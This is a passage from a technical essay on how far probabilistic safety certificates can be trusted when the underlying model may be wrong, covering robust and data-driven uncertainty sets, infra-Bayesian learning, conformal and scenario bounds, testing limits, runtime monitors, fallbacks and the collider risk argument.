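The worst-case failure probability over n + 1 steps is then 0.74 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.023. It would be 0.011 with point estimates of 0.9, 0.095 and 0.005. The program calculates this worst case for every state and action, keeps the action with the lowest one in each state, and repeats until it reaches the horizon.

This works because the opponent can choose separately for each state and action, a property called rectangularity. If the intervals in different states depend on each other, even evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that step-by-step calculation works in general only for rectangular sets, including a looser kind in which the opponent chooses separately for each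 state but not for each action.

The bound can be much too pessimistic when the opponent chooses probabilities separately at each step. For example, a drone leans into the wind after meeting a gust, so it crashes if it meets a gust at one crossing and still air at the next, but not otherwise. The engineer knows that the probability of a gust is the same at both crossings and lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If it is q, the drone crashes with probability q(1 − q), which is never more than 0.25. A rectangular set also includes worlds that the engineer knows are impossible, where the probability differs between crossings. The opponent can therefore use 0.9 at the first crossing and 0.1 at the second, which raises the bound to 0.81.

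### Sets defined by a distance

An engineer can also define an ambiguity set, which contains every distribution within some distance of a reference distribution, instead of limiting each probability. Suilen and colleagues describe the version for the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities and twice the total variation distance. If the radius is r, the opponent moves up to r/2 of probability from the safest next states to the most dangerous one.

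Total variation distance describes a push poorly. Adding a push of 0.05 to the platform's noise gives a distribution at a total variation distance of 0.988 from the original, and a set of models large enough to include it rules out almost nothing. The Wasserstein distance fits better. It is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so a constant push of 0.05 gives a distance of exactly 0.05. *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2025) lets the disturbance at each step follow any distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of a nominal one.

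But a Wasserstein set with a radius of 0.05 limits only the average distance, so besides small pushes it allows a jolt of 1.2 units with a probability of 4 percent per step (an average of 0.048). With such jolts, the platform fails within 100 steps 98 percent of the time. The set therefore gives no useful bound, whereas limiting every push to 0.05 gives a bound of 0.04. Distances of higher order penalise long moves more heavily, but even at order 2, which uses the root mean square, the set allows enough jolts to make the platform fail 16 percent of the time.

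One can bound the effect of rare long moves separately. If the average move is at most μ, Markov's inequality gives a probability of at most μ/R for a move longer than R. The failure probability over T steps is then at most the bound for pushes up to R, plus Tμ/R. For the platform with R = 0.05, the second term is at most 0.01 only if μ is at most 0.000005, and the total bound is then 0.05. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) has a similar term, which depends on the ratio between the Wasserstein radius and the size of the deviations that the method already covers.

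### Choosing the set from data

An engineer can make a set of models just wide enough to contain the true one with a chosen confidence. Suppose the push is constant and 100 measured disturbances average exactly zero. With 95 percent confidence, the push is at most about 0.002 in size, and the platform's bound is 0.0104. If the engineer accepts only a one-in-a-million chance of a misleading sample, the limit on the push rises to 0.005 and the bound to 0.0111.

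*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) separates two probabilities in the result. The outer probability, β, limits the chance that the dataset was misleading and the certificate is therefore invalid. The inner probability describes how often the system meets its specification if the certificate is valid. The failure probability for the whole procedure, from collecting the data to running the system once, is at most β plus the certified failure bound. For the platform, that is about 0.06 at 95 percent confidence and 0.011 at the stricter level, so the wider set of models gives the lower total.

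The sum can mislead anyone who builds many platforms from one dataset. If the sample happens to be unrepresentative, the certificate is wrong for every platform, and running them longer does not average out the error.

Shrinking a set of models takes much more data than raising the confidence that it contains the truth, because the data needed grows only logarithmically with the confidence required. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses a standard formula for the L1 radius around observed frequencies, √(2L/N). Here N is the number of visits to a state and action, and L grows with the number of states and with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the chance that any of the sets misses the truth. For a system with 10 states, 2 actions and 20,000 episodes of 100 steps, the radius after 10,000 visits is 0.075 for δ = 0.05 and 0.088 for δ = 10^−6.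 But a radius of 0.088 lets the opponent add 0.044 per step to the probability of a transition to failure, unless the engineer can rule out that transition on other grounds. Over 100 steps, this makes failure almost certain. Reducing the extra probability to 0.0001 per step would take more than two billion visits to every state and action.

*Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) shows how the width of probability intervals affects proved bounds. The method divides a continuous system into cells, estimates an interval for the probability of each transition between them, and certifies a probability of reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states. For a pendulum with the same dynamics in both cases, the certified probability was 0.203 with 1,000 samples and the looser of two ways to compute the intervals, and 0.761 with 10,000 samples and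 the tighter way. The certificate assumes the worst probabilities within the intervals, so wider intervals allow a higher probability of failure at every step, and the losses accumulate.

The confidence level accounts only for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample. Every method also makes assumptions about what the samples represent. *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) centres its set of distributions on the observed disturbances and chooses the radius based on how many there are. This requires independent samples from one fixed distribution. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) instead infers a set of distributions from several training datasets, to allow for a varying distribution. This can reveal differences between the conditions sampled so far, but new conditions may differ more.

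Assumptions about the dynamics are harder to avoid. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) includes a method for linear systems in which the engineer knows the equations exactly but not the noise distribution. According to *DARSY* (2026), which presents a software tool for building such models from data, other methods allow completely unknown dynamics but assume a known Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the system's behaviour can differ between nearby states. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) assumes such limits for each coordinate and that the coordinates of the next state are independent given the current state and action.

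Suppose measurements on the platform show no push at the mark, and the engineer knows from a Lipschitz constant that the push changes by at most 0.05 per unit of distance. The push is then at most 0.05 anywhere inside the failure line, which gives the bound of 0.04 without any measurements away from the mark. But this assumption is false for the earlier floor that suddenly slopes half a unit from the mark, so the engineer has to get the constant from something other than data from near the mark, such as knowledge of how the floor was built.

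The same problem arises when the system is an AI agent. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) builds sets of transition probabilities for agents that use software tools. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the sets contain the true probabilities, and the failure bounds then hold for every controller at once. Developers can therefore replace the agent without collecting new data, as long as the environment responds to actions in the same way.

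However, the method describes the environment with a limited number of abstract states, and the next state may depend on more than the current one. The paper includes a test for this. In a simplified version of one test environment, the distribution of the next state differed by up to 0.184 in L1 distance depending on the previous state. When the test also took the previous action into account, the largest difference was 0.630, although each comparison then had fewer observations. Such a dependence can put the true process outside the set however small δ is.

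### Credal sets and infra-Bayesianism

Intervals and ambiguity sets are usually credal sets, which are closed convex sets of probability distributions. Convex means that the set contains every weighted average of its members. Including these averages doesn't change the worst-case expected value, because an average of distributions can never have a worse expected value than the worst of them.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) explains the idea with an urn of 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. If a player knows only that the probability of red is between 0.4 and 0.6, a bet that pays $100 for red has a worst-case expected value of $40, and so does the same bet on black. Many people value both bets below $50, which no single probability for red can explain.

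Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making built on sets of models. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents it as a solution for cases where a Bayesian's prior leaves out the truth. Its hypotheses are partial descriptions of the world. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) gives the example of a car whose motion is limited by physics, while the driver may do anything within those limits. A learner can discover the limits without a model of the driver.

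There is a good reason to certify against a set of models. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that any family of models that includes an exact description of the physical world would be far too large to use, because the world is much more complex than the learner. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, add the case of two players who try to learn each other's strategies. A strategy that does well against every strategy in a class may itself fall outside that class, so at least one player may face an opponent whose strategy is not in the class that player considered.

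The theory also has its own rule for updating on observations. Ordinary conditioning discards the outcomes that did not happen. This can make an agent that plans for the worst case abandon a good plan halfway through, because the worst model before an observation may differ from the worst model after it. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps the expected reward from the discarded outcomes as a fixed amount attached to each model, so its later choices agree with its original plan. If every hypothesis contains a single distribution and the agent assigns ordinary probabilities to the hypotheses, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

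### What the learning guarantees say

Appel and Kosoy state their guarantee for a learner that repeatedly chooses an action, sees an outcome and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis M assigns a credal set of outcome distributions to each action. The environment is consistent with M if, after every possible history, the distribution of the next outcome lies in the set for the chosen action. Within that set, the distribution may vary arbitrarily, including in response to the learner's past choices.

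Let V be the highest expected reward per round that any action guarantees under M in the worst case. The learner's regret after T rounds is

T × V − (expected total reward),

in the consistent environment that is worst for the learner. For several classes of hypotheses, Appel and Kosoy prove that some algorithm keeps the regret below a constant times √T, up to logarithmic factors, for every hypothesis in the class. If any hypothesis holds, the learner's average reward therefore eventually reaches at least that hypothesis's V, or comes arbitrarily close to it. If several hold, this is true for the most favourable of them.

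This guarantee limits total regret, and it allows many failures during learning. In one setting, a round is an entire episode with H steps, S states and A actions, and the regret over T episodes is of order √(H²S³AT). Suppose an episode earns 1 if it is safe and 0 if it fails. With 10 steps, 10 states and 2 actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound allows about 450,000 more failures in the first million episodes than the policy with the best worst-case performance would have. The bound on the average excess falls below one failure per 100 episodes only after two billion episodes. The actual number of failures may be far lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. Each episode also starts afresh, so the result does not cover a failure that prevents any further episodes.

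*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) compares a worst-case agent with Bayesian agents in simulations. The simulations give observed rates, not proved bounds, but they show both the benefit and the drawback of planning for the worst case. An agent chooses between two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, without knowing which is which. In a risky world, the better arm sometimes loses 1,000 instead. The reported regrets imply that the agent plays 100 rounds and that each pull of the better arm has a 1 percent chance of this catastrophe.

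The Bayesian agent has a prior probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent has no probability for this and assumes the worst. Both use ordinary probabilities for which arm is better. Regret here means the shortfall from the best policy for the true world:

| Worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
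| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

A trap with a prior probability of 1 percent lowers the better arm's expected reward only from 0.7 to 0.6, so the Bayesian agent keeps pulling that arm. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids that risk, but in the mostly safe worlds it takes the worse arm in almost every round. Taking the worse arm in every round would give a regret of 40.

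The experiment tests a bad prior rather than a missing model. Both agents' lists include the risky world, and a Bayesian with the right prior does exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. The infra-Bayesian agent also differs from the learner in Appel and Kosoy's theorem. If "safe" and "risky" were separate hypotheses, that learner would have to earn about 0.7 per round in safe worlds in the long run to have low regret on both. It could find out which world it was in only by trying the better arm and risking a catastrophe.

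Appel and Kosoy's general algorithm is not computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient one for a special case in which the arms and outcomes form balls in ordinary space and each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints on the average outcome. A simpler version of their learner starts with a small region of average outcomes that it treats as possible, and chooses the arm with the best worst case in that region. After playing the arm many times, it averages the outcomes and enlarges the region if the average lies outside it. It never learns about outcomes that the environment could produce but doesn't, and it doesn't need to, because those outcomes never reduce its reward. The efficient algorithm has regret of order √T, but several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard.

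### When no hypothesis holds

Infra-Bayesianism allows the exact environment to be missing from the class, but some hypothesis in the class still has to be true of it. Appel and Kosoy define regret only for environments consistent with the given hypothesis. If the environment is consistent with none of them, the theorem gives no bound on the learner's reward. Kosoy states in *Ambiguous Online Learning* that the mistake bounds there assume a true hypothesis and that the paper does not consider the case where there is none.

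Suppose a learner for the platform has nine hypotheses, which limit the push to 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.09. If the real push never exceeds 0.05, the five hypotheses with limits of 0.05 or more are true, however complicated the causes of the push. If the real push is 0.1, all nine are false. The engineer could add a hypothesis that allows any push, which is certain to be true. But under that hypothesis every controller is certain to fail in the worst case, so a platform that failed every time would still satisfy the guarantee.

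## Can tests and monitoring of the real system make up for a wrong model?

A set of models protects only against the worlds it contains, and somebody has to choose the set. Running the real platform avoids this choice because the runs involve the actual floor, motor and disturbances, even if nobody can describe them. An engineer can use these runs in place of a noise model, to test a finished design, or to detect during operation that the model no longer fits.

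### Bounds from past runs

Suppose an engineer runs the platform 99 times, for 100 steps each, and records the largest distance from the mark in every run. The largest of these 99 distances is 0.09. If a new run is done under the same conditions and all the runs are independent, each of the 100 runs is equally likely to have the largest distance. The new run therefore has at most a 1 percent chance of exceeding 0.09. This argument does not require an equation of motion or a noise distribution.

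Conformal prediction, a statistical method that *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys for use in control, can set a limit from past runs. In the simplest case, the engineer gives every run a score, sorts the K past scores from lowest to highest, and takes the one at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the limit. A new run's score then exceeds the limit with probability at most δ. The runs only have to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. The method needs at least (1 − δ)/δ past runs to give a limit, which is 99 for a δ of 1 percent and 999,999 for one in a million.

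The 1 percent is an average over all the datasets the engineer might have collected. For 37 percent of those datasets, the real probability of exceeding the limit is above 1 percent, and for 5 percent of them it is above 3 percent. A guarantee for the dataset in hand needs two numbers:

*With confidence at least 1 − β over the past runs, a new run exceeds the limit with probability at most δ.*

For a δ of 1 percent and 95 percent confidence, 299 runs are enough if the engineer uses the largest score as the limit. The survey's general formulas are simpler to apply but need more runs. One needs about 15,000 here, and another, designed for small δ, needs about 1,600.

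The scenario approach covers cases where the same data also help to choose the design. The engineer picks the best values for k adjustable numbers, such as the coefficients of a certificate, subject to a constraint that has to hold for each of N independent samples. If the problem is convex, the theorem in Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, gives the required number of samples as

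N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + k).

With confidence at least 1 − β, a new sample then violates the constraint with probability at most ε.

In a convex problem with k adjustable numbers and N samples, at most k of the samples determine the solution, and removing any other sample changes nothing. If a new sample violates the solution, the solution has to change, so the new sample must be among the k or fewer that determine the solution for all N + 1. Every sample is equally likely to be in that group, so the average probability of a violation is at most k/(N + 1). *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) derives this bound from conformal prediction. It also shows that conformal prediction is a scenario problem with one adjustable number.

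With ten adjustable numbers, an ε of 1 percent and a β of one in a million, the formula gives a requirement of about 4,800 samples. Raising the confidence by lowering β to 10^−10 increases this only to 6,600, but lowering the failure probability ε to one in a million instead increases it to 48 million.

The meaning of ε depends on what the engineer samples. If the samples are states at which a program checks a certificate's conditions, ε is the share of states where the conditions may fail. Samari and colleagues warn that rare but critical violations may remain. The engineer can use a Lipschitz constant to extend the check to the states between samples, but the number of samples needed to cover the state space with a grid grows exponentially with its dimension.

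Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, sample whole trajectories instead and bound the probability that a neural certificate fails on a new trajectory. A neural network has far too many parameters for the formula above, so their bound depends on how many of the sampled trajectories were needed to determine the trained certificate. That number may be small even for a large network.

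### Certificates for unknown noise

The platform's first certificate was meaningless without a time horizon, because normally distributed noise can be arbitrarily large. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, obtain a guarantee for unlimited time by assuming that disturbances stay within a known range. They also assume that the dynamics are known, but they don't need to know the probability distribution of the disturbances.

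1. Find a region inside the safe set that the system can never leave, whatever disturbances in the range occur. This step needs no samples.
2. Draw M independent disturbances, and find a function h that is positive only at safe states. Until the system reaches the region, h has to grow by at least a factor γ per step under every sampled disturbance. Because h cannot exceed some maximum H, a system that starts with h at b or more must then arrive within about log(H/b)/log γ steps. Call this number K.

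Let m be the number of coefficients in h. By the scenario approach, if M is at least (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m), then with confidence at least 1 − δ, each step meets the growth condition with probability at least 1 − ε. In that case, the system reaches the region safely and stays safe forever with probability at least (1 − ε)^K, where K counts only the steps on the way to the region.

In one example, ε is 0.03 and the confidence is 99.9 percent. From one starting point, the system needs at most two steps to reach the region, so it stays safe forever with probability at least 0.94. An earlier method for finite horizons guarantees a safety probability of only 0.97^T over T steps, which is below 0.05 after 100 steps.

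The guarantee of permanent safety depends heavily on the assumed range of disturbances. Wu and colleagues prove that if the safe set contains no region of this kind, the system will eventually fail from every starting point. Disturbances of at most 0.05 can never move the platform further than 0.5 from the mark, so it is safe forever. But if disturbances can reach 0.11, however rarely, a long enough series of them will eventually push the platform over the failure line. No sample can rule this out, because future disturbances may be larger than any observed so far.

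If the dynamics are also unknown, much less can be guaranteed. In *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) consider guarantees over many steps generally infeasible without prior knowledge such as a Lipschitz constant. They instead guarantee safety one step at a time. With confidence at least 1 − δ, for at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of the safe states, the next state is also safe with probability at least 1 − α₂.

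The paper proposes applying this again at every step, though it notes that this does not make every trajectory safe. But α₁ is a share of the state space, not of the system's time. One percent of the platform's safe range is a band 0.02 wide. If that band lies around the mark, the platform spends about a third of its time in it. The paper also criticises an earlier guarantee for using the same confidence allowance at several stages, which may make the total chance of a misleading result higher than stated.

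### Where the samples come from

All these bounds replace assumptions about the noise, and sometimes about the dynamics, with the assumption that the samples are independent and come from the conditions of deployment. Samari and colleagues note that collecting many independent runs is slow, costly and disruptive, so the methods that need them are mainly suited to simulators. But a simulator contains a model, and the bound doesn't account for errors in it. If a million simulated runs on a level floor all finish without failure, the bound on the failure probability is three in a million, even if the real floor is tilted.

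*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that if deployment differs from calibration by ρ in total variation, the error probability rises by at most ρ. If the real platform is subject to a push of 0.001 that the simulator lacks, the total variation distance between real and simulated 100-step runs is 0.38. A 1 percent bound from simulation then becomes 39 percent for the real platform, although such a small push does almost no harm.

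*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) assumes a limit on how much deployment differs from calibration and widens the prediction margins to match. It measures the difference with an f-divergence, a class of measures that includes total variation and KL divergence. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026) generate data for new environments with a diffusion model and use the wider margins to cover the model's errors, which still requires someone to supply a limit on the difference.

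Deployment itself can also change the distribution. The data may depend on the decision, as in *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026), or engineers may update the controller after calibration, a problem that *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses.

### Three billion trials

Testing the finished system under real conditions does not rely on the simulator. If the system fails with probability p in each independent trial, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). This falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. After n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on p is therefore about 3/n. Showing at this confidence level that p is at most 10^−9 takes about three billion trials with no failures, or 4.7 billion with one failure.

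Tests are very good at exposing errors that make failure common. In the world with a constant push of 0.1, the platform fails more than 70 percent of the time, so the chance that it passes five runs in a row is below 0.3 percent. But confirming the sharper certificate's bound of 1.2 × 10^−7 would take 25 million runs. A certificate can give such a small bound with far less data only because it relies on more assumptions.

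Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing can establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. Their main example is a failure probability of 10^−9 for a ten-hour mission, which means an average of about 10^10 hours between failures. Testers running one copy of the system would wait 1.1 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years on average.

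Butler and Finelli also examine the usual ways around this problem. One is to extrapolate from the bugs that testers have found and repaired. In one of six experimental programs, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

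Running tests faster than real time helps only with slow systems. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs per second and typically uses much of its computer's capacity, so there is little room to speed it up. Even if a system handles only one input per minute and its tests run a thousand times faster than real time, testing would take 19 to 66 years, depending on the program, to find the last bug that must be found.

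Another way is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail independently in one run out of 100,000, both fail in one run out of ten billion. But if one in a thousand of the first version's failures comes from a mistake that both teams made, the joint failure rate is a hundred times as high. Detecting such a small overlap by experiment takes about as much testing as measuring the joint failure rate directly.

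Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar limit by Bayesian reasoning. Suppose all failure rates λ are equally plausible before testing. After t hours without a failure, the posterior density of λ is t·e^(−λt), and the probability of surviving another t hours is

∫ t·e^(−λt) · e^(−λt) dλ = 1/2.

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand without failing, which is no assurance that it will last a billion. A more optimistic prior raises that chance, but most of the assurance then comes from the prior.

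Later work has mostly accepted this limit. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expect expert judgement to remain necessary, and study what can be cautiously concluded from an expert's partial confidence in a claim.

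According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, its most demanding level, but notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. The difficulty depends on how often the system must act. An emergency shutdown system at SIL 4 must have a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands, which 30,000 trials can show. A system in continuous control must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, which takes 300 million hours of testing to show. A fleet of 100,000 machines would collect those hours in about four months, but only after deployment and only if nobody changed the software during that time.

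### Measuring the gap between simulator and hardware

Simulated runs are easy to produce, so an engineer might use a few hardware runs to measure how far the simulator is off. Suppose the simulator's distribution of scores is known exactly. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality implies that, after n hardware runs, the observed share of runs below any score is within √(1.84/n) of the true share, with 95 percent confidence. For 1,000 runs the margin is 0.043, so an error of four percentage points in the simulator could go unnoticed.

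Reducing that margin to one in a million would take 1.8 trillion hardware runs, whereas three million runs without a failure would establish a failure probability of one in a million without a simulator. Comparing whole distributions is therefore a poor way to validate a simulator for rare failures.

Measuring the quantities on which the proof depends is far more efficient. For B = x², these are the mean and variance of the disturbances. With as few as 100 measured disturbances from a single run, the engineer can put an upper limit of about 0.002 on a constant push, and the bound from this certificate then rises only from 0.01 to 0.012. The earlier certificate that separates the push from the noise gives 0.0104. But the engineer is again relying on part of the model, namely that the push is constant, that the controller pulls the platform back by a tenth per step, and that the variance is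 right.

### How quickly a monitor notices

A runtime monitor makes this kind of comparison while the platform operates. Suppose the engineer wants to detect a constant push of 0.001. After each step, the monitor calculates the disturbance from the two positions as x' − 0.9x. It divides the probability density of that disturbance under the model with the push by its density under the original model. It then multiplies these likelihood ratios over all steps so far and raises an alarm when the product L reaches 1/α.

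1. While the model is right, each ratio has an expected value of 1, so L is a supermartingale that starts at 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that L ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most α over the platform's entire life.
2. If the push is real, each step raises log L on average by the KL divergence of the pushed distribution from the model.
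3. An alarm requires log L to reach log(1/α), which takes roughly log(1/α) divided by the KL divergence per step.

This is a one-sided form of the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. For an α of one in a thousand, log(1/α) is 6.9. The table gives the delay for several changes, each with a monitor designed to detect it:

| Change | KL divergence per step | Steps until the alarm | Failure probability over 100 steps |
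|---|---|---|---|
| Push of 0.1 | 50 | 1 | above 0.7 |
| Noise doubled | 0.81 | about 9 | below 10^−100 |
| Noise halved | 0.32 | about 22 | lower than before |
| Push of 0.001 | 0.005 | about 1,400 | below 10^−400 |

The monitor detects the one dangerous change immediately and takes longest to detect a harmless one. An engineer who doesn't know which change to expect can average L over many alternatives and still keep the limit on false alarms. With 100 equally weighted alternatives, log L for the right one has to rise by a further 4.6, so the push of 0.001 takes about 2,300 steps to detect.

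An alarm shows that something has changed, but the change may be an improvement, such as noise falling by half. In a COVID-19 case study in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), two standard tests detected a shift in every prediction task but could not distinguish the tasks where conformal prediction failed badly from those where it still worked.

For complicated robots, nobody can write down the likelihoods. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes a monitor for a two-armed robot that needs only successful runs for calibration. The monitor gives each new run an anomaly score and raises an alarm if the score is above the 1 − α quantile of the scores from successful runs. This limits false alarms to a share α of normal runs. It does not limit missed failures, since a monitor that never raised an alarm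 would meet the same guarantee.

Consecutive moments within a run are also strongly related, so they cannot count as independent samples. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore calibrates its detector on scores from complete runs. The runs must still be independent of each other, and wear, sensor drift or a change of operator can make new runs differ from the calibration data.

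Other monitors detect danger instead of change. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), the monitor predicts the next part of the trajectory and uses conformal prediction to set a margin around it. If any trajectory within that margin would violate the specification, a safety override takes control.

These kinds of monitor don't help against a fault that causes failure the first time it occurs. Suppose the platform is subject to the one-in-a-million jolt from earlier, with a size of 1.2, and the monitor is designed to detect exactly this fault. The KL divergence is 0.0072 per step, so the formula predicts an alarm after about 960 steps, but the alarm actually comes after a million steps on average, at the same moment as the failure. The formula works only when evidence arrives gradually, and here nearly all of it comes from the jolt itself, which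 raises log L by about 7,200 in one step. Each ordinary step before the jolt is very slight evidence that the fault is absent.

### What the fallback has to guarantee

An alarm is useful only if a safe action is still available. Wang and colleagues describe a common arrangement, the safety filter, which combines a monitor, a fallback controller and a rule for when to intervene. The system stays safe if it starts in a region where the fallback can keep it, and if the filter replaces every action that fails the monitor's check. This result assumes the real system's dynamics match the model's.

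If the alarm means the dynamics have changed, the fallback has to work under the new dynamics. It also has to work from every state the system may have reached by the time the fallback takes over, and keep working until somebody has repaired the system or shut it down safely.

Suppose the platform's fallback moves it halfway back to the mark at every step, instead of a tenth of the way. The engineer doesn't use this controller all the time because it wears out the motor. With the fallback, the total effect of a push is at most twice its size. If no push exceeds 0.2, and the fallback takes over within 0.4 of the mark, the platform can fail only if the noise alone moves it another 0.6. By the same calculation as before, the probability of this over the next 100 steps is at most 0.01/0.36, or 2.8 percent.

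With a push of 0.1, the original controller lets the platform drift to an average position of 0.34 after four steps and 0.41 after five. This leaves about four steps for both the alarm and the switch to the fallback, and the alarm takes only one. The overall failure probability is at most the probability that the platform gets further than 0.4 from the mark before the fallback takes over, plus the 2.8 percent.

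The fallback's bound also comes from a model, but one with weaker assumptions. This model allows any push up to 0.2, while the original controller has no useful bound once pushes can reach 0.1. But it still assumes that the motor works. If a faulty motor causes the push, the fallback may fail along with the original controller, so a separate brake would be a better fallback.

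## How should doubt about the model enter the number?

Tests, monitors and fallbacks limit the damage that a wrong model can do, but an engineer who has used all of them will still have some doubt about the model. A certificate has no place for that doubt. The rules of probability provide one:

P(failure) = P(failure | model holds) × P(model holds) + P(failure | model fails) × P(model fails).

The vertical bar means "given that". The certificate supplies an upper bound on P(failure | model holds), and the engineer has to get the other figures elsewhere.

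"The model holds" means that each assumption behind the proof is either true of the real system or errs on the safe side. It doesn't mean that the model is exactly true, since hardly any model is.

Suppose the certified failure probability is 10^−9, the model fails with probability 0.001, and the system fails with probability 0.01 if the model does. The total is

10^−9 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 10^−5,

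which is ten thousand times the certified figure. A better proof that lowered the certified figure to 10^−12 would reduce the total by only 0.01 percent. A much looser proof, with a bound of 10^−6, would raise it by a tenth. Halving the probability that the model fails would halve the total. So once the certified figure is far below the doubt, further proof effort achieves almost nothing, and the engineer does better to look for a weaker bound that rests on safer assumptions.

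### Particle colliders

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies this formula to catastrophic risks, replacing the correctness of the model with the soundness of a scientific argument. If a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the probability given that the report's argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the probability of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million.

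To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues use retractions of biomedical papers. The raw rate is 6.3 per 100,000 papers, but a statistical model suggests it would be between 100 and 1,000 per 100,000 if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, because many errors never lead to a retraction. They also acknowledge that the hard sciences may be less prone to error.

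Their main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth, perhaps by creating a hypothetical form of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. A 1999 analysis for a collider at Brookhaven in the United States put this risk below 2 × 10^−9 per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the bound.

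The analysis was flawed because it relied on planets and stars having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but observers can exist only where their own planet has survived. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected bound was 10^−12 per year, lower than the original. The episode supports assigning a substantial probability to flaws in safety arguments, but it also illustrates that a flawed argument doesn't make a disaster likely.

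Ord and colleagues apply the formula to the Large Hadron Collider at CERN by working backwards from an acceptable risk. The destruction of the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, so if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the product of P(argument flawed) and P(disaster | argument flawed) must be below 1.5 × 10^−7. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent, and they knew of no argument for so low a figure. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist had spoken of disaster probabilities below 10^−40. Replacing 10^−9 with 10^−40 would make no practical difference to this calculation.

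The collider's safety analysis was stronger than a single chain of reasoning because it had several layers, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail. Any black holes the collider made should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they could be dangerous only if they shed their electric charge quickly, which known physics also seems to rule out. If that was wrong too, similar black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

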